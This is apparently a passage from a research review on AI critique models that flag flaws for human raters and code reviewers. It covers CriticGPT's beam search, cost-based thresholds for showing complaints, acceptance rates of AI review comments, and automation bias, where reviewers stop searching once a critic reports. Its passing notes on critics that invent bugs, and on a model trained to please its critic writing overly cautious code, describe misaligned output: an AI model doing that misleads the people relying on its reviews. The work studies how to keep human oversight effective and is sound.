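If contractors recheck 1,000 "flawless" answers without a critic, they will mark down about 60. If a critic flags 250 of those answers and contractors mark down 24% of the flagged ones, they will also mark down 60. The critic therefore leads to more corrections only if it flags more than a quarter of the answers.

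Even at 250 flags, the critic would have let people make the same number of corrections after checking a quarter as many answers. This makes it useful for deciding which answers deserve a second look, which is a different benefit from helping someone judge a particular answer.

Some of the 24% may also be mistakes, since a contractor who has just read a confident critique might mark down a good answer. Asking other contractors to review the same flagged answers without the critiques would help show how much of the difference came from selecting the answers and how much from reading the critiques.

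### When the right answer is known

Most of these results depend on somebody's opinion of whether a complaint is true. Both research teams also tried a more direct test, which produced much weaker results. People chose the better of two answers, and the researchers checked their choices against a separate standard.

McAleese and colleagues tested contractors on difficult competition programming problems. Each contractor saw two solutions, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked. The critiques didn't help significantly.

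This was a hard test for the critic. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that would challenge people, but the critic, an early version without the later search procedure, got only one attempt at each critique. The contractors also couldn't run the code to test the critic's complaints, which made specific complaints much less useful.

Saunders and colleagues also started with a comparison task. They treated the combined judgement of five unaided labellers as the right answer and tested whether critiques brought a single labeller closer to it. Human-written critiques helped significantly, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the task because it needed so much labelling.

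These two results show that it is easier to get people to list more flaws than to get them to choose the better answer, which is what a reviewer needs to do when approving or rejecting something. Neither result rules out that critiques can improve a verdict.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, report somewhat better results on multiple-choice exam questions. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees and chose questions that would be too hard for most of them. The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly alone, after reading two AI answers, and after also reading two AI critiques of those answers. The last column shows how often the AI critiques reached the right answer.

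| Questions and AI model | Person alone | With AI answers | With answers and critiques | AI critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 47.7% |
| Maths, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 61.7% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 61.7% |

People did better than the critiques they read, so they weren't just copying them. But most of the improvement over working alone came from seeing the answers. The critiques added only two or three points in maths and about eight in English, on small sets of questions. Each critique also ended by choosing an answer, so the experiment partly tested an assistant that recommends answers.

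### Flaws the critic didn't mention

Neither OpenAI experiment separated the errors that the critic flagged from those it missed, so the results don't show whether reviewers kept looking for errors on their own.

The planted flaws in the summaries show how much this matters. Labellers with the critic found 45% of them. Suppose that a labeller always accepts a complaint that describes the planted flaw. If the critic's list included the flaw for 25% of the summaries, labellers must have found about 27% of the remaining flaws by themselves, the same as the overall rate for people working alone. But if the list included it for 40% of the summaries, they found only about 8% of the rest:

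0.40 + 0.60 × 0.08 ≈ 0.45

The published result is consistent with both cases. In the first, people search about as hard as before, and the critic's finds add to what they find themselves. In the second, people have almost stopped searching, unless the flaws the critic missed were also much harder for people to find.

Labellers who had the critic's help listed about 50% more complaints than unaided labellers. They copied about as many complaints from the critic as unaided labellers wrote in total, so they must have written roughly half as many of their own. This could be harmless, because they didn't need to write complaints that the critic had already made. It could also mean that they stopped looking once they had a list that seemed long enough.

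Saunders and colleagues released the critic's suggestions, the labellers' complaints and the descriptions of the planted flaws, so someone could use them to work out which explanation is right. A separate experiment with 29 developers deals with missed errors in code.

### From better reviews to better models

OpenAI wanted better reviews so that it could train better models, but neither experiment tested whether the reviews had that effect. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would run RLHF with and without critics for the human raters, then compare the code the resulting models write. They considered this too expensive and instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and a better model.

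Reviewers plausibly find more flaws with a critic's help, unless they come to share the critic's biases. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows how such shared biases might go unnoticed. People in the study labelled quotations, a fairly subjective task, and some of them reviewed labels suggested by a language model. The researchers then scored the model against the human labels, combining several people's choices by majority vote. When they used labels from people who had seen a Llama model's suggestions, that model's average score rose by about 0.35, to 0.79 out of 1.

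The model hadn't changed, but it appeared more accurate because people's labels had moved towards its suggestions. A critic could well have a smaller effect, since critiques are less direct than suggested labels. But if a company trains a model on critic-assisted ratings and tests it on more of them, a bias shared by both sets would raise the score in the same way. McAleese and colleagues note that few long-term studies have followed such assistance in production and tracked the quality of the final model.

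## Deciding how much the critic should flag

A critic's developers must decide how likely a complaint has to be to identify a real flaw before the critic shows it. A lower threshold shows reviewers more real flaws, but it also takes more of their time and adds nitpicks and spurious complaints, not all of which were filtered out by the contractors who worked with CriticGPT. The best setting depends on how much damage a missed flaw would do and how long a complaint takes to check.

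### Why longer critiques catch more and invent more

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Longer critiques were also more likely to contain a spurious complaint or a nitpick. Similarly, models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

Part of this is arithmetic, because raters judged whether a critique contained any fake problem. If each complaint has a 10% chance of being fake, precision is 90% however many complaints a critique makes, but a critique with three complaints has a 27% chance of containing a fake one, and a critique with ten has a 65% chance.

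Precision usually falls as well, because a critic that lists its strongest complaints first has only weaker ones left to add. In the ranked reviews that Yang and colleagues collected, the gains from additional complaints shrank quickly. On bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code went into the project, Claude Opus 5 identified the known bug in its first complaint 48.3% of the time, in its first three 71.2%, in its first five 79.6% and in its first ten 86.0%.

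Yang and colleagues also tried telling the critics to be more comprehensive. The table gives the results for the same set of bugs, counting up to ten complaints per code change.

| Model | Complaints per change | Known bugs found | Extra complaints per extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.72 → 3.90 | 66.6% → 74.2% | About 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.71 → 4.40 | 71.5% → 78.4% | About 24 |
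| Claude Opus 5 | 5.76 → 9.26 | 86.0% → 87.2% | About 290 |

Opus 5 already wrote long reviews, so asking it for more complaints added hundreds of them for each additional known bug it found. The increase in known bugs found is small enough that it could be chance. The last column doesn't measure precision, because some of the extra complaints may have been true.

Reviewers don't have to see everything a critic writes. With Opus 4.8, the same instruction raised the share of known bugs in the first three complaints from 65.9% to 69.5%. A team could therefore ask for a long list, have the critic rank it by severity and show people only the top three. This would work less well with Opus 5, where the share in the first three barely moved on these bugs and fell by about two points on bugs that people found only later.

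### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues wanted to adjust the balance between precision and recall without training a new critic each time. After reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT had high precision but low recall. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the critic keep adding comments and then picks the best critique. It relies on CriticGPT attaching each comment to a quotation from the code, and on the reward model from its training, which can score any critique.

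1. The search starts a critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to quote some code and comment on it. The critic writes four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores all four, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the end signal from each of the two, along with the last paragraph if it contains no quotation. It adds the opening marker again, and the critic writes four continuations of each critique.
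4. The search keeps the best two of these eight and extends them in the same way, until it has completed four rounds.
5. It then chooses one critique from all those written in any round.

The first round produces four critiques, and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8. That makes 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 candidates, some short and some long. The search picks the one with the highest total of

reward score + *b* × number of quotations

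where *b* is a bonus for length. Take three invented candidates: one with two quotations and a reward score of 1.0, one with four and a score of 0.7, and one with six and a score of 0.1. With no bonus, the shortest wins. With *b* = 0.2, the totals are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3, so the critique with four quotations wins. With *b* = 0.4 they are 1.8, 2.3 and 2.5, and the longest wins despite its poor score.

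The researchers tried four values of *b*, which gave CriticGPT critiques with an average of two, three, four or five quotations. They used the setting that averaged four quotations for most of their results.

Forcing the critic to quote another piece of code means it must find something to criticize even if nothing is wrong. Only the reward model can filter out these false complaints. If it gives a plausible but false complaint a high score, the search may well choose that complaint, and more candidates mean more chances for this to happen. The results also depend on the underlying critic, since the same search with ordinary ChatGPT produced more comprehensive critiques but never reached high precision.

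The search lets a developer choose a balance but doesn't show which is best. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would help RLHF most, and they considered it too expensive to train a separate model for each.

### What a complaint is worth

OpenAI's later code reviewer uses a more direct rule. Trębacz and colleagues want the expected benefit of a complaint to outweigh the trouble it causes, which they write as

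value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

where P means probability. They don't publish any figures for the costs, but invented ones show how the rule behaves. Say that a real bug would take 60 minutes to track down later, that checking the complaint takes 5 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes on top of the check, perhaps because someone starts rewriting code that worked. If *p* is the chance that the complaint is correct, it breaks even when

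60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*) = 0

This gives 70*p* = 15, so the complaint is worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If the complaint is instead about a confusing error message, and fixing it early saves only 8 minutes, the equation becomes 18*p* = 15 and the chance must be more than about 83%.

In general, the break-even point is

*p* = (checking + false alarm) / (saved + false alarm)

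If a correct complaint saves only as much time as it takes to check, complaints of that kind must be correct 100% of the time to break even. That is why nitpicks can do harm even when they are true. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

The rule applies to each complaint separately, so a critic's average precision can mislead. In the next invented example, which uses the same costs as before, a critic makes five complaints, ordered from most to least likely to be correct.

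| Chance of being correct | Net minutes if a real flaw costs 60 | Net minutes if a real flaw costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +48 | +1.2 |
| 70% | +34 | −2.4 |
| 50% | +20 | −6 |
| 30% | +6 | −9.6 |
| 10% | −8 | −13.2 |

The five complaints have an average precision of 50%, far above the 21% needed for serious bugs, but checking the last one still wastes time. If the flaws are minor, the critic should show only the first complaint.

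The time that complaints take up is hard to estimate. Some take an hour to check, as one did for Trębacz, and a complaint like that gains nothing if it saves only an hour. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, AI reviews didn't save expert developers any time. False alarms probably also do more harm as they accumulate, because reviewers start to skim. If each one takes up 30 minutes instead of 10, a complaint about the 60-minute bug needs a 39% chance of being correct to break even, up from 21%. But a complaint about a security hole that would take up two working days is worth raising even with less than a 2% chance of being correct.

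Because these costs vary between projects, Trębacz and colleagues let teams adjust the reviewer with written instructions. A team can ask for only the most certain and critical problems, or for as many findings as possible.

### Why a critic used in training can flag more

The same rule sets a much lower threshold when no person reads the complaints. An automated critic can check a code-writing model's work during training, when checking a complaint takes almost no human time. A false alarm lowers the reward for one good piece of code among many thousands. If that harm is equivalent to losing about a minute of someone's time, and catching a real bug still saves 60 minutes, a complaint is worth making when it has more than a 2% chance of being correct. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept an overly sensitive critic at this stage.

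Random false alarms mostly cancel out over a long training run, but a critic that always flags the same harmless habit will train the model to avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its critic may write overly cautious or stylized code that frustrates reviewers.

Unlike a training program, people can stop using a critic that is wrong too often, and then its recall no longer matters. Trębacz and colleagues therefore gave up some recall for higher precision in the reviewer that OpenAI's engineers use.

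CriticGPT falls between the two groups. OpenAI built it to improve training data, but contractors read its critiques, so its false alarms took up their time and could also end up in the ratings. Anyone setting up a critic should consider who will have to check what it flags, as well as whether it is for training or everyday use.

### How current critics compare

In published comparisons, tools differ widely in how they balance recall, the share of reference issues they find, against precision, the share of their complaints that match a reference issue. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) uses 1,505 reference comments to compare its developers' own tool, also called OpenCodeReview, with others. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max had 23–29% recall but only 7–8% precision. The developers' tool had 12–20% recall and 25–38% precision. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made few complaints, with 5%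 recall and 28% precision.

These precision figures are probably too low, because a correct complaint counts as wrong if it isn't among the reference comments. Putting 7% into OpenAI's formula therefore wouldn't show that the tool is worthless. The comparison is more useful for showing how much the same tool's results can change with a different model. With Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code's precision rose to 16% and its recall fell to 13%.

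A critic can also have poor recall even when most of its comments are useful. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested nine review systems on 174 code changes, each with one known bug. AI judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Any valid suggestion counted as useful, including one about style, so a critic could score well for usefulness with nitpicks alone.

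The best systems in that test found about a third of the known bugs, while Opus 5 found 71.9% in Yang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different bugs and different critics. Apart from Gemini Code Assist, whose workings Google doesn't disclose, the systems in the earlier-mentioned test used older or smaller models that couldn't open other files or run code. Their performance is therefore weak evidence of how well the best current critics would do.

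Pereira and colleagues also had each model reread its own review, look for bugs it had missed and remove obvious mistakes. This raised both the share of known bugs found and the share of useful comments for all four models they tried. Critics that find almost the same share of bugs can still differ greatly in how much of people's time they waste. After rereading their reviews, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini each found about 33% of the bugs, but GPT-5 mini's share of useful comments was 17 points lower.

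Companies use extra computation in a similar way. When Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer a larger budget for each review, the increase mostly reduced false alarms, since the reviewer had already found many of the serious known issues on a small budget. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool that has several agents look for bugs, then verifies their findings before posting any. An average review takes about 20 minutes. The company says its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but engineers presumably don't mark the false findings they ignore.

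### What developers do with complaints

Several groups have tracked how developers respond to critics in everyday work:

- Trębacz and colleagues counted how often the author of a code change edited the code after a comment from OpenAI's reviewer.
- Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. They checked whether developers adopted the replacement code that reviewers suggested.
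- Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, looked at 54,713 comments from three AI tools and counted how many someone had marked as resolved.
- Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied 4,335 code changes at Beko, a home appliance company. An AI tool reviewed 1,568 of them, and developers had to label what they did with each comment.
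- *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) covers 31,073 comments from a tool called CodeRabbit, each with the developer's response.

| Study | What counted as success | Success rate for AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code | 46% on code written by Codex, 53% on code written by people |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code went into the project | 16.6%, compared with 56.5% for human suggestions |
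| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the comment as resolved | 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor, 54.8% for Codex |
| Cihan and colleagues | The author labelled the comment as resolved | 73.8% |
| *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | The developer accepted the comment | 36.4% |

The rates range from 17% to 74% largely because the studies counted different things. Zhong and colleagues used the strictest test, which required that the project accept the change and that the final code be closer to the suggestion than to the original. When they instead counted any related edit that directly followed a review comment, AI reviewers of human-written code succeeded 24.5% of the time and human reviewers 47.6%. The human rate was about twice the AI rate by this count, compared with more than three times under the strict test.

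Human reviewers were also more selective. They included replacement code in only about a fifth of their conversations, while AI reviewers did so in more than half. And a developer may find it harder to ignore a colleague who has to approve the change.

Clicking a "resolved" button is a much weaker test, since someone can click it just to clear the page. Developers at Beko had a reason to click because they had to deal with the comments before they could complete a change. They labelled about 1,040 comments as resolved, but Cihan and colleagues counted only 157 later updates to the code. One update can deal with several comments, so the labels aren't necessarily wrong, but they may well overstate how many comments developers actually resolved.

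The Beko study also shows that useful comments can slow people down. The average time to close a code change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the tool arrived. It rose in two of the three projects and fell by about half in the other, so the tool may not have been the only cause. The tool left 3.65 comments per change, all of which someone had to read, while human reviewers had been leaving 0.31.

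OpenAI's reviewer comments less often, on 36% of the changes that Codex writes entirely by itself. More than 80% of user reactions to its comments are positive, but users who don't react may think less of the comments.

### Why an ignored complaint may still be true

Developers turn down complaints for many reasons. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. Only 28.7% were incorrect. In another 24.0% of cases, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the critic was right about the flaw. This could easily happen with the file-path function. A careful reviewer would act on CriticGPT's complaint but reject the suggested `commonpath` line because it doesn't handle symbolic links.

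In 16.4% of cases the suggestion was unnecessary or the code already handled the problem, and in 10.2% the developer preferred another approach. In most of the other cases, developers planned to make the fix later or said they had already made it, though the researchers found no matching update.

Counting every unadopted suggestion as false gives the critics a precision of 16.6%. If the reasons in this sample held for all the unadopted suggestions, only about 24% of all suggestions would be incorrect. Neither figure is reliable. At least 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment, so the sample comes from the minority of developers who replied.

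Cynthia and colleagues found much the same when they read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment, often with a reply such as "Fixed", but hadn't marked it as resolved. Another 112 concerned code the developer had written that way on purpose, and only 67 comments were incorrect.

Acceptance doesn't prove that a complaint is true, either. Comments that included replacement code had a success rate of 75.5%, compared with 64.6% for other comments. Those complaints may have been better, but a one-click fix is also easier to accept without much thought. Zhong and colleagues found that the AI suggestions developers adopted tended to make code longer and more complex than the human suggestions they adopted.

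A low acceptance rate still counts against a critic, because a true complaint that nobody acts on takes time to read and brings no benefit. In OpenAI's formula, it makes sense to count a complaint as "correct" only if it is true and worth acting on. To measure precision in the strict sense, the share of complaints that are true, people have to check each complaint in a sample.

### Checking one complaint

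A short example from McAleese and colleagues is useful for practice. The task was to write two Python functions, one to encrypt a string and one to decrypt it. CriticGPT generated one complaint that the decrypting function returned raw bytes instead of text, and another that the encrypting function had no error handling for messages that aren't strings. A reviewer could check each complaint in five steps.

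1. Locate the problem. Find the exact line and read the code around it. This alone disposes of some spurious complaints. In one case that Cynthia and colleagues describe, a critic warned that a change had removed some setup steps, but those steps had never existed. In another, the code already handled the problem four lines above the comment. In the encryption example, the decrypting function does return its result without converting it to text.

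2. Restate the claim as a test, in the form "with this input, the program does this, but it should do that". For the complaint about bytes, the test is to encrypt the word "hello" and decrypt it again. The program should return the text "hello", but according to the critic it returns bytes. The word "should" has to come from the task and not from the critic. The complaint about error handling fails here, because the task promised a string. If a complaint can't be put in this form, it may be a matter of taste, or too vague to check.

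3. Reproduce the failure. Run the test in a safe copy of the project. For the encryption example this takes a minute, and Python prints `b'hello'`, where the *b* shows that the result is bytes. If nothing goes wrong, check that the test really meets the conditions in the complaint before rejecting it, since some bugs appear only with certain settings or timing. It helps to set a time limit based on how serious the flaw would be. After fixing the flaw, run the same test again, since a critic's suggested repair can be incomplete, as it was for the file-path function.

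4. Judge the severity from what would happen to a user, and ignore the critic's tone. All three of the sample critiques that McAleese and colleagues print end by saying that the issues must or need to be fixed, and one of those critiques contains at least one invented bug. Returning bytes would break a program that expects text, but the developer would probably notice on the first run, so this flaw is real and moderately important.

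5. Record the decision with a label that keeps truth separate from action. Possible labels are "true and fixed", "true but postponed", "true but too minor", "false" and "could not tell". Beko's "won't fix" label covered both faulty comments and comments that developers couldn't implement, so nobody can work out the tool's precision from it. It is also worth noting how long the check took. If 40 of 100 checked complaints turn out to be true, the critic's precision on similar work is probably between 30% and 50%, and the team can put its own figures into OpenAI's formula to decide which kinds of complaint to keep showing.

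## What happens to the errors the critic misses

Whatever threshold a team sets, the critic will leave some real flaws out of its report, and only the reviewer can catch those. To test how well reviewers do this, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave developers programs with seeded errors and compared the reviews they wrote with and without an AI's list of issues.

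### Three ways to review a stopwatch

The 29 participants had programmed for an average of 11.4 years, and all but one worked as developers at the time. They reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines, including a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers put 48 errors into the six programs, each of which had a Java and a Python version. Most were maintenance problems, such as duplicated code or documentation that no longer matched the code. The rest were bugs, such as an option for hexadecimal numbers that used base 8 instead of base 16.

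The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, one in each of these ways:

- **Alone.**
- **Starting from ChatGPT's review.** GPT-4 wrote it in response to a one-sentence request for a detailed code review.
- **Starting from a complete review.** The researchers wrote it themselves, covering every seeded error, and had ChatGPT rephrase it. They told developers it was automatic.

The complete review represented a future critic with perfect recall. In both assisted versions, the comments were already in the code editor, and developers could keep, change or delete them and add their own. Some people didn't finish, so the researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 of each type, balanced across the programs.

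| | Alone | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review | – | 7.1 of 8.8 | 4.0 of 4.0 |
| Seeded errors found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
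| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. (The averages in the table give 81%, presumably because developers rejected more from the longer reviews.) Their reports grew by about four issues, but they found no more of the seeded errors than people working alone. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of those errors on average, so the developers added very few. The hexadecimal bug was one of the errors ChatGPT missed.

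Most of the extra issues were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The seeded errors averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found alone averaged 1.8, and the other issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6.

A typical assisted review covered about as many lines as an unassisted one, but the assisted reviews covered fewer lines in total because developers who started from the same supplied review commented on the same places. On the Java number converter, three people working alone raised eight issues in places that neither of the others mentioned, while three people with ChatGPT's review raised three such issues. A company that has two people check each change would therefore get less from the second person if both started from the same review.

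Developers didn't save time, even with the complete review, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance. People who had found half the seeded errors felt about as sure of their reviews as people who had been given all of them, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor indicator of how much they have missed.

Tufano and colleagues warn that their study may be too small. In their statistical model, ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the chance of finding a seeded error, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving the odds to doubling them. Someone who finds half the errors alone might therefore find anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of them with the review. The reviews came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the result may not hold for newer critics.

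### How much the reviewer must still find

The earlier formula for team recall assumed that the reviewer accepts every true complaint. If the reviewer accepts only a share *a* of them, it becomes

team recall = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

As before, *r* is the critic's recall and *u* is the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer still finds. The first part of the formula counts errors that the critic flags and the reviewer accepts. The second counts errors that the reviewer finds without help. If the reviewer rejects a true complaint, the formula counts that error as missed.

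With ChatGPT's review, *r* was 0.42, and people working alone found 0.50 of the seeded errors. If developers had accepted every true complaint and then found half of the remaining errors, the team would have reached

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

The actual figure was 0.50. Assuming that developers accepted 90% of the true complaints, this implies

*u* = (0.50 − 0.42 × 0.9) / 0.58 ≈ 0.21

So they would have found only about a fifth of what ChatGPT missed. This is also the break-even point. With these numbers, a reviewer does better with the critic than without it only if *u* is above 21%.

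This calculation is only illustrative because it mixes an average (42%) with medians (the two 50% figures). It also uses a value of *a* based on all of ChatGPT's issues, although *a* should be the rate for true issues only. If *a* is 0.81, the break-even point rises to about 28%.

At least part of the fall from 50% to 21% may reflect how hard the errors were rather than a drop in effort, because the errors that ChatGPT can find are probably easier for people too. Suppose that developers working alone would have found 70% of the errors that ChatGPT flagged. To find half of all the errors, they must then have found about 36% of those it missed, so the drop is from 36% to 21%. If they would have found 90% of the flagged errors, they would have found only 21% of the others, so there is no drop.

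Tufano and colleagues think that the supplied review biased the developers' search, and assisted reviews did cluster on the same lines, which supports their explanation. If people stop searching when they have a critique, the team needs to change how they work, perhaps by showing the critique only after the reviewer's own pass. If instead the critic and the reviewer find the same errors, the team needs a different critic. The researchers published their data, so someone could check how often unaided developers found each error that ChatGPT missed.

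### What a stronger critic changes

Critics have improved a lot since that experiment. Claude Opus 5 listed 71.9% of known bugs among its top five complaints in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. The worst AI system caught 30, the best caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93.

The next table shows the formula's results for recall figures like these, assuming that reviewers accept 90% of true complaints and would find half the errors working alone.

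| Critic's recall | Team recall if the reviewer finds nothing else | Team recall if the reviewer finds half of the rest | Break-even *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 62% | 33% |
| 42% | 38% | 67% | 21% |
| 72% | 65% | 79% | None needed |
| 93% | 84% | 87% | None needed |

Once the critic's recall passes about 56% (0.50 divided by 0.9), even a reviewer who only checks the critic's complaints finds more errors than one working alone. The share of errors missed by not searching further also shrinks as the critic improves, from 29 percentage points with ChatGPT's review to 14 with a critic at 72% recall and between three and four at 93%.

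That is a strong argument for using a good critic even if it makes people lazy, but it depends on the reviewer. Someone who would find 70% of the errors alone needs to find 56% of the errors missed by a critic with 42% recall to do as well as they would without it. If that person stopped searching entirely, the critic would need about 78% recall to make up for it.

The formula also treats all errors as equal and doesn't show which ones remain. In Litvak's test, seven errors got past every system, and all seven were pieces of information deleted from a paper. Adding more of the same critics would not help a reviewer who has stopped asking what a paper left out. Yang and colleagues found that critics were weaker on large, mixed code changes and on bugs that depend on code elsewhere in the project. A reviewer with limited time to search unaided should probably spend it where critics are weak.

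However, critics also find errors that people miss. Opus 5's top five complaints included 64.2% of the bugs that the original review missed and that were found later. The calculation above, based on the concern that a critic only repeats the reviewer's own finds, is probably too pessimistic for a critic like this.

### Marks on mammograms

Doctors and office workers used software that flags possible problems long before language models could write critiques. These aids resemble critics more than answer assistants do, because they point to places worth checking.

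Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that may show cancer, and a human reader then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers do when the software is wrong. They gave 20 readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, and chose the cases so that the software missed 20 of the 30 cancers. The readers did so badly that the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the software, to find out whether the cases were just too hard.

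| Cancers | Recalled with the software | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The difficulty of the cases was only part of the explanation. Across the 20 cancers that the software missed, *u* was 57% without the software and 39% with it. The gap was largest for images with no marks, the equivalent of a clean review. It remained when the researchers left out six cancers that may have been invisible on any mammogram. The difference for correctly marked cancers could be due to chance.

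Readers with the software also did better on healthy patients whose images had no marks, correctly clearing 94% of them, compared with 88% for readers without it. They seem to have treated the absence of marks as a sign of health, which made them more likely to clear healthy patients but also more likely to miss disease the software hadn't marked.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Readers may have looked less carefully at unmarked images, or they may have seen something suspicious and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. Telling reviewers to keep searching may not prevent the second kind of error. In the file-path example, a reviewer might feel uneasy about the `startswith()` line but dismiss the concern because the critic didn't flag it.

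The two groups of readers weren't randomly assigned, so some of the gap may come from differences between them. The test was also unfair to the readers who had the software's marks. They knew the software from an earlier trial, in which it missed around 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. Ten of them, half the group, answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial. Relying on it that much might have been sensible at its old level of performance, but they couldn't tell that it had got worse. A programming team could easily end up in the same position after moving a critic from a small project to a large one.

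### Who loses most

In that earlier trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases both with and without the software, which made no significant difference on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the results and found that the average hid two opposite effects. For the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy cases, the software increased recall of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, it reduced recall of the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points. These results are tentative because the researchers drew the groups after seeing the data, and the second group had only six readers.

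In a study by Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, students made more proofreading errors with a spelling and grammar checker than without one. He had 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter, half of them with Microsoft Word's coloured underlining. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that students with high verbal test scores made an average of five errors without the software and 16 with it, while students with lower scores averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it.

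Those totals combine different kinds of mistake, including places where the software underlined something that was correct. Galletta's team later added graduate students and counted each kind separately. For real errors that the software underlined, it brought weaker writers up to the level of stronger ones. For errors it missed, the stronger writers left about twice as many uncorrected as they did with the software off, and they lost their advantage over the weaker writers.

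This is roughly what we would expect from the formula, since a reviewer who finds few errors alone loses little by giving up the search. It is inconvenient for companies, because the people they most want checking important work may be the ones a critic can harm.

Seeing someone else's comment doesn't always narrow a reviewer's search. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review a code change containing two bugs of different kinds. Some also saw a comment about another bug of one of those kinds. The researchers expected the comment to distract them from the other kind, but found no sign that it did. When the comment pointed out a missing check for empty values, which developers often don't think about, it made them more likely to find a second missing check. A good complaint may therefore raise *u* for similar errors.

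But that was a single comment, apparently from a colleague, which few people would mistake for a full inspection. A critic's report looks much more like a complete list of errors.

### When the critic reports nothing

A review with no comments looks even more complete, and such reviews are common. OpenAI's code reviewer leaves no comments on 64% of the changes that Codex writes by itself. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT's review of the Python stopwatch raised no issues, although the program contained four planted errors.

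A clean review is evidence that the work is good. If 20 out of 100 code changes contain a serious bug, and a critic with 70% recall flags 14 of them and makes no false complaints, the other 86 changes get a clean review and six of those have a serious bug. A clean review therefore lowers the risk of a serious bug from 20% to 7%, or about one in 14. With a critic at 40% recall, the reviewer would see the same empty report, but 12 of 92 clean reviews, or 13%, would be wrong.

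Reviewers can estimate a critic's precision by checking its complaints, but they rarely learn its recall, the share of errors it catches. If the complaints keep turning out to be true, people may well start to trust clean reviews too, where the critic reports no errors, even though the reliability of those reviews depends on recall. Developers make this worse when they raise the threshold for complaints to reduce false alarms. The complaints become more believable, but the critic also misses more errors, so a clean review is weaker evidence that the work is correct.

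Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI, who warned that teams might treat a clean review as a guarantee, have some evidence that their own engineers haven't done so, or at least that it hasn't cancelled out the benefits. They report fewer cases in which an approved change later needed a bug fix, but give no figures. The models that write the code were also improving, which could have reduced the number of fixes by itself, and some bugs take months to surface. Even if the AI reviewer caused the whole drop, engineers may still be searching less than they used to, because a strong enough critic can reduce the number of escaped bugs even while *u* falls.

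### Few recent experiments

Hardly any experiments from 2025 or 2026 give people an AI's list of flaws and then count the errors missing from the list. Most recent studies measure something related.

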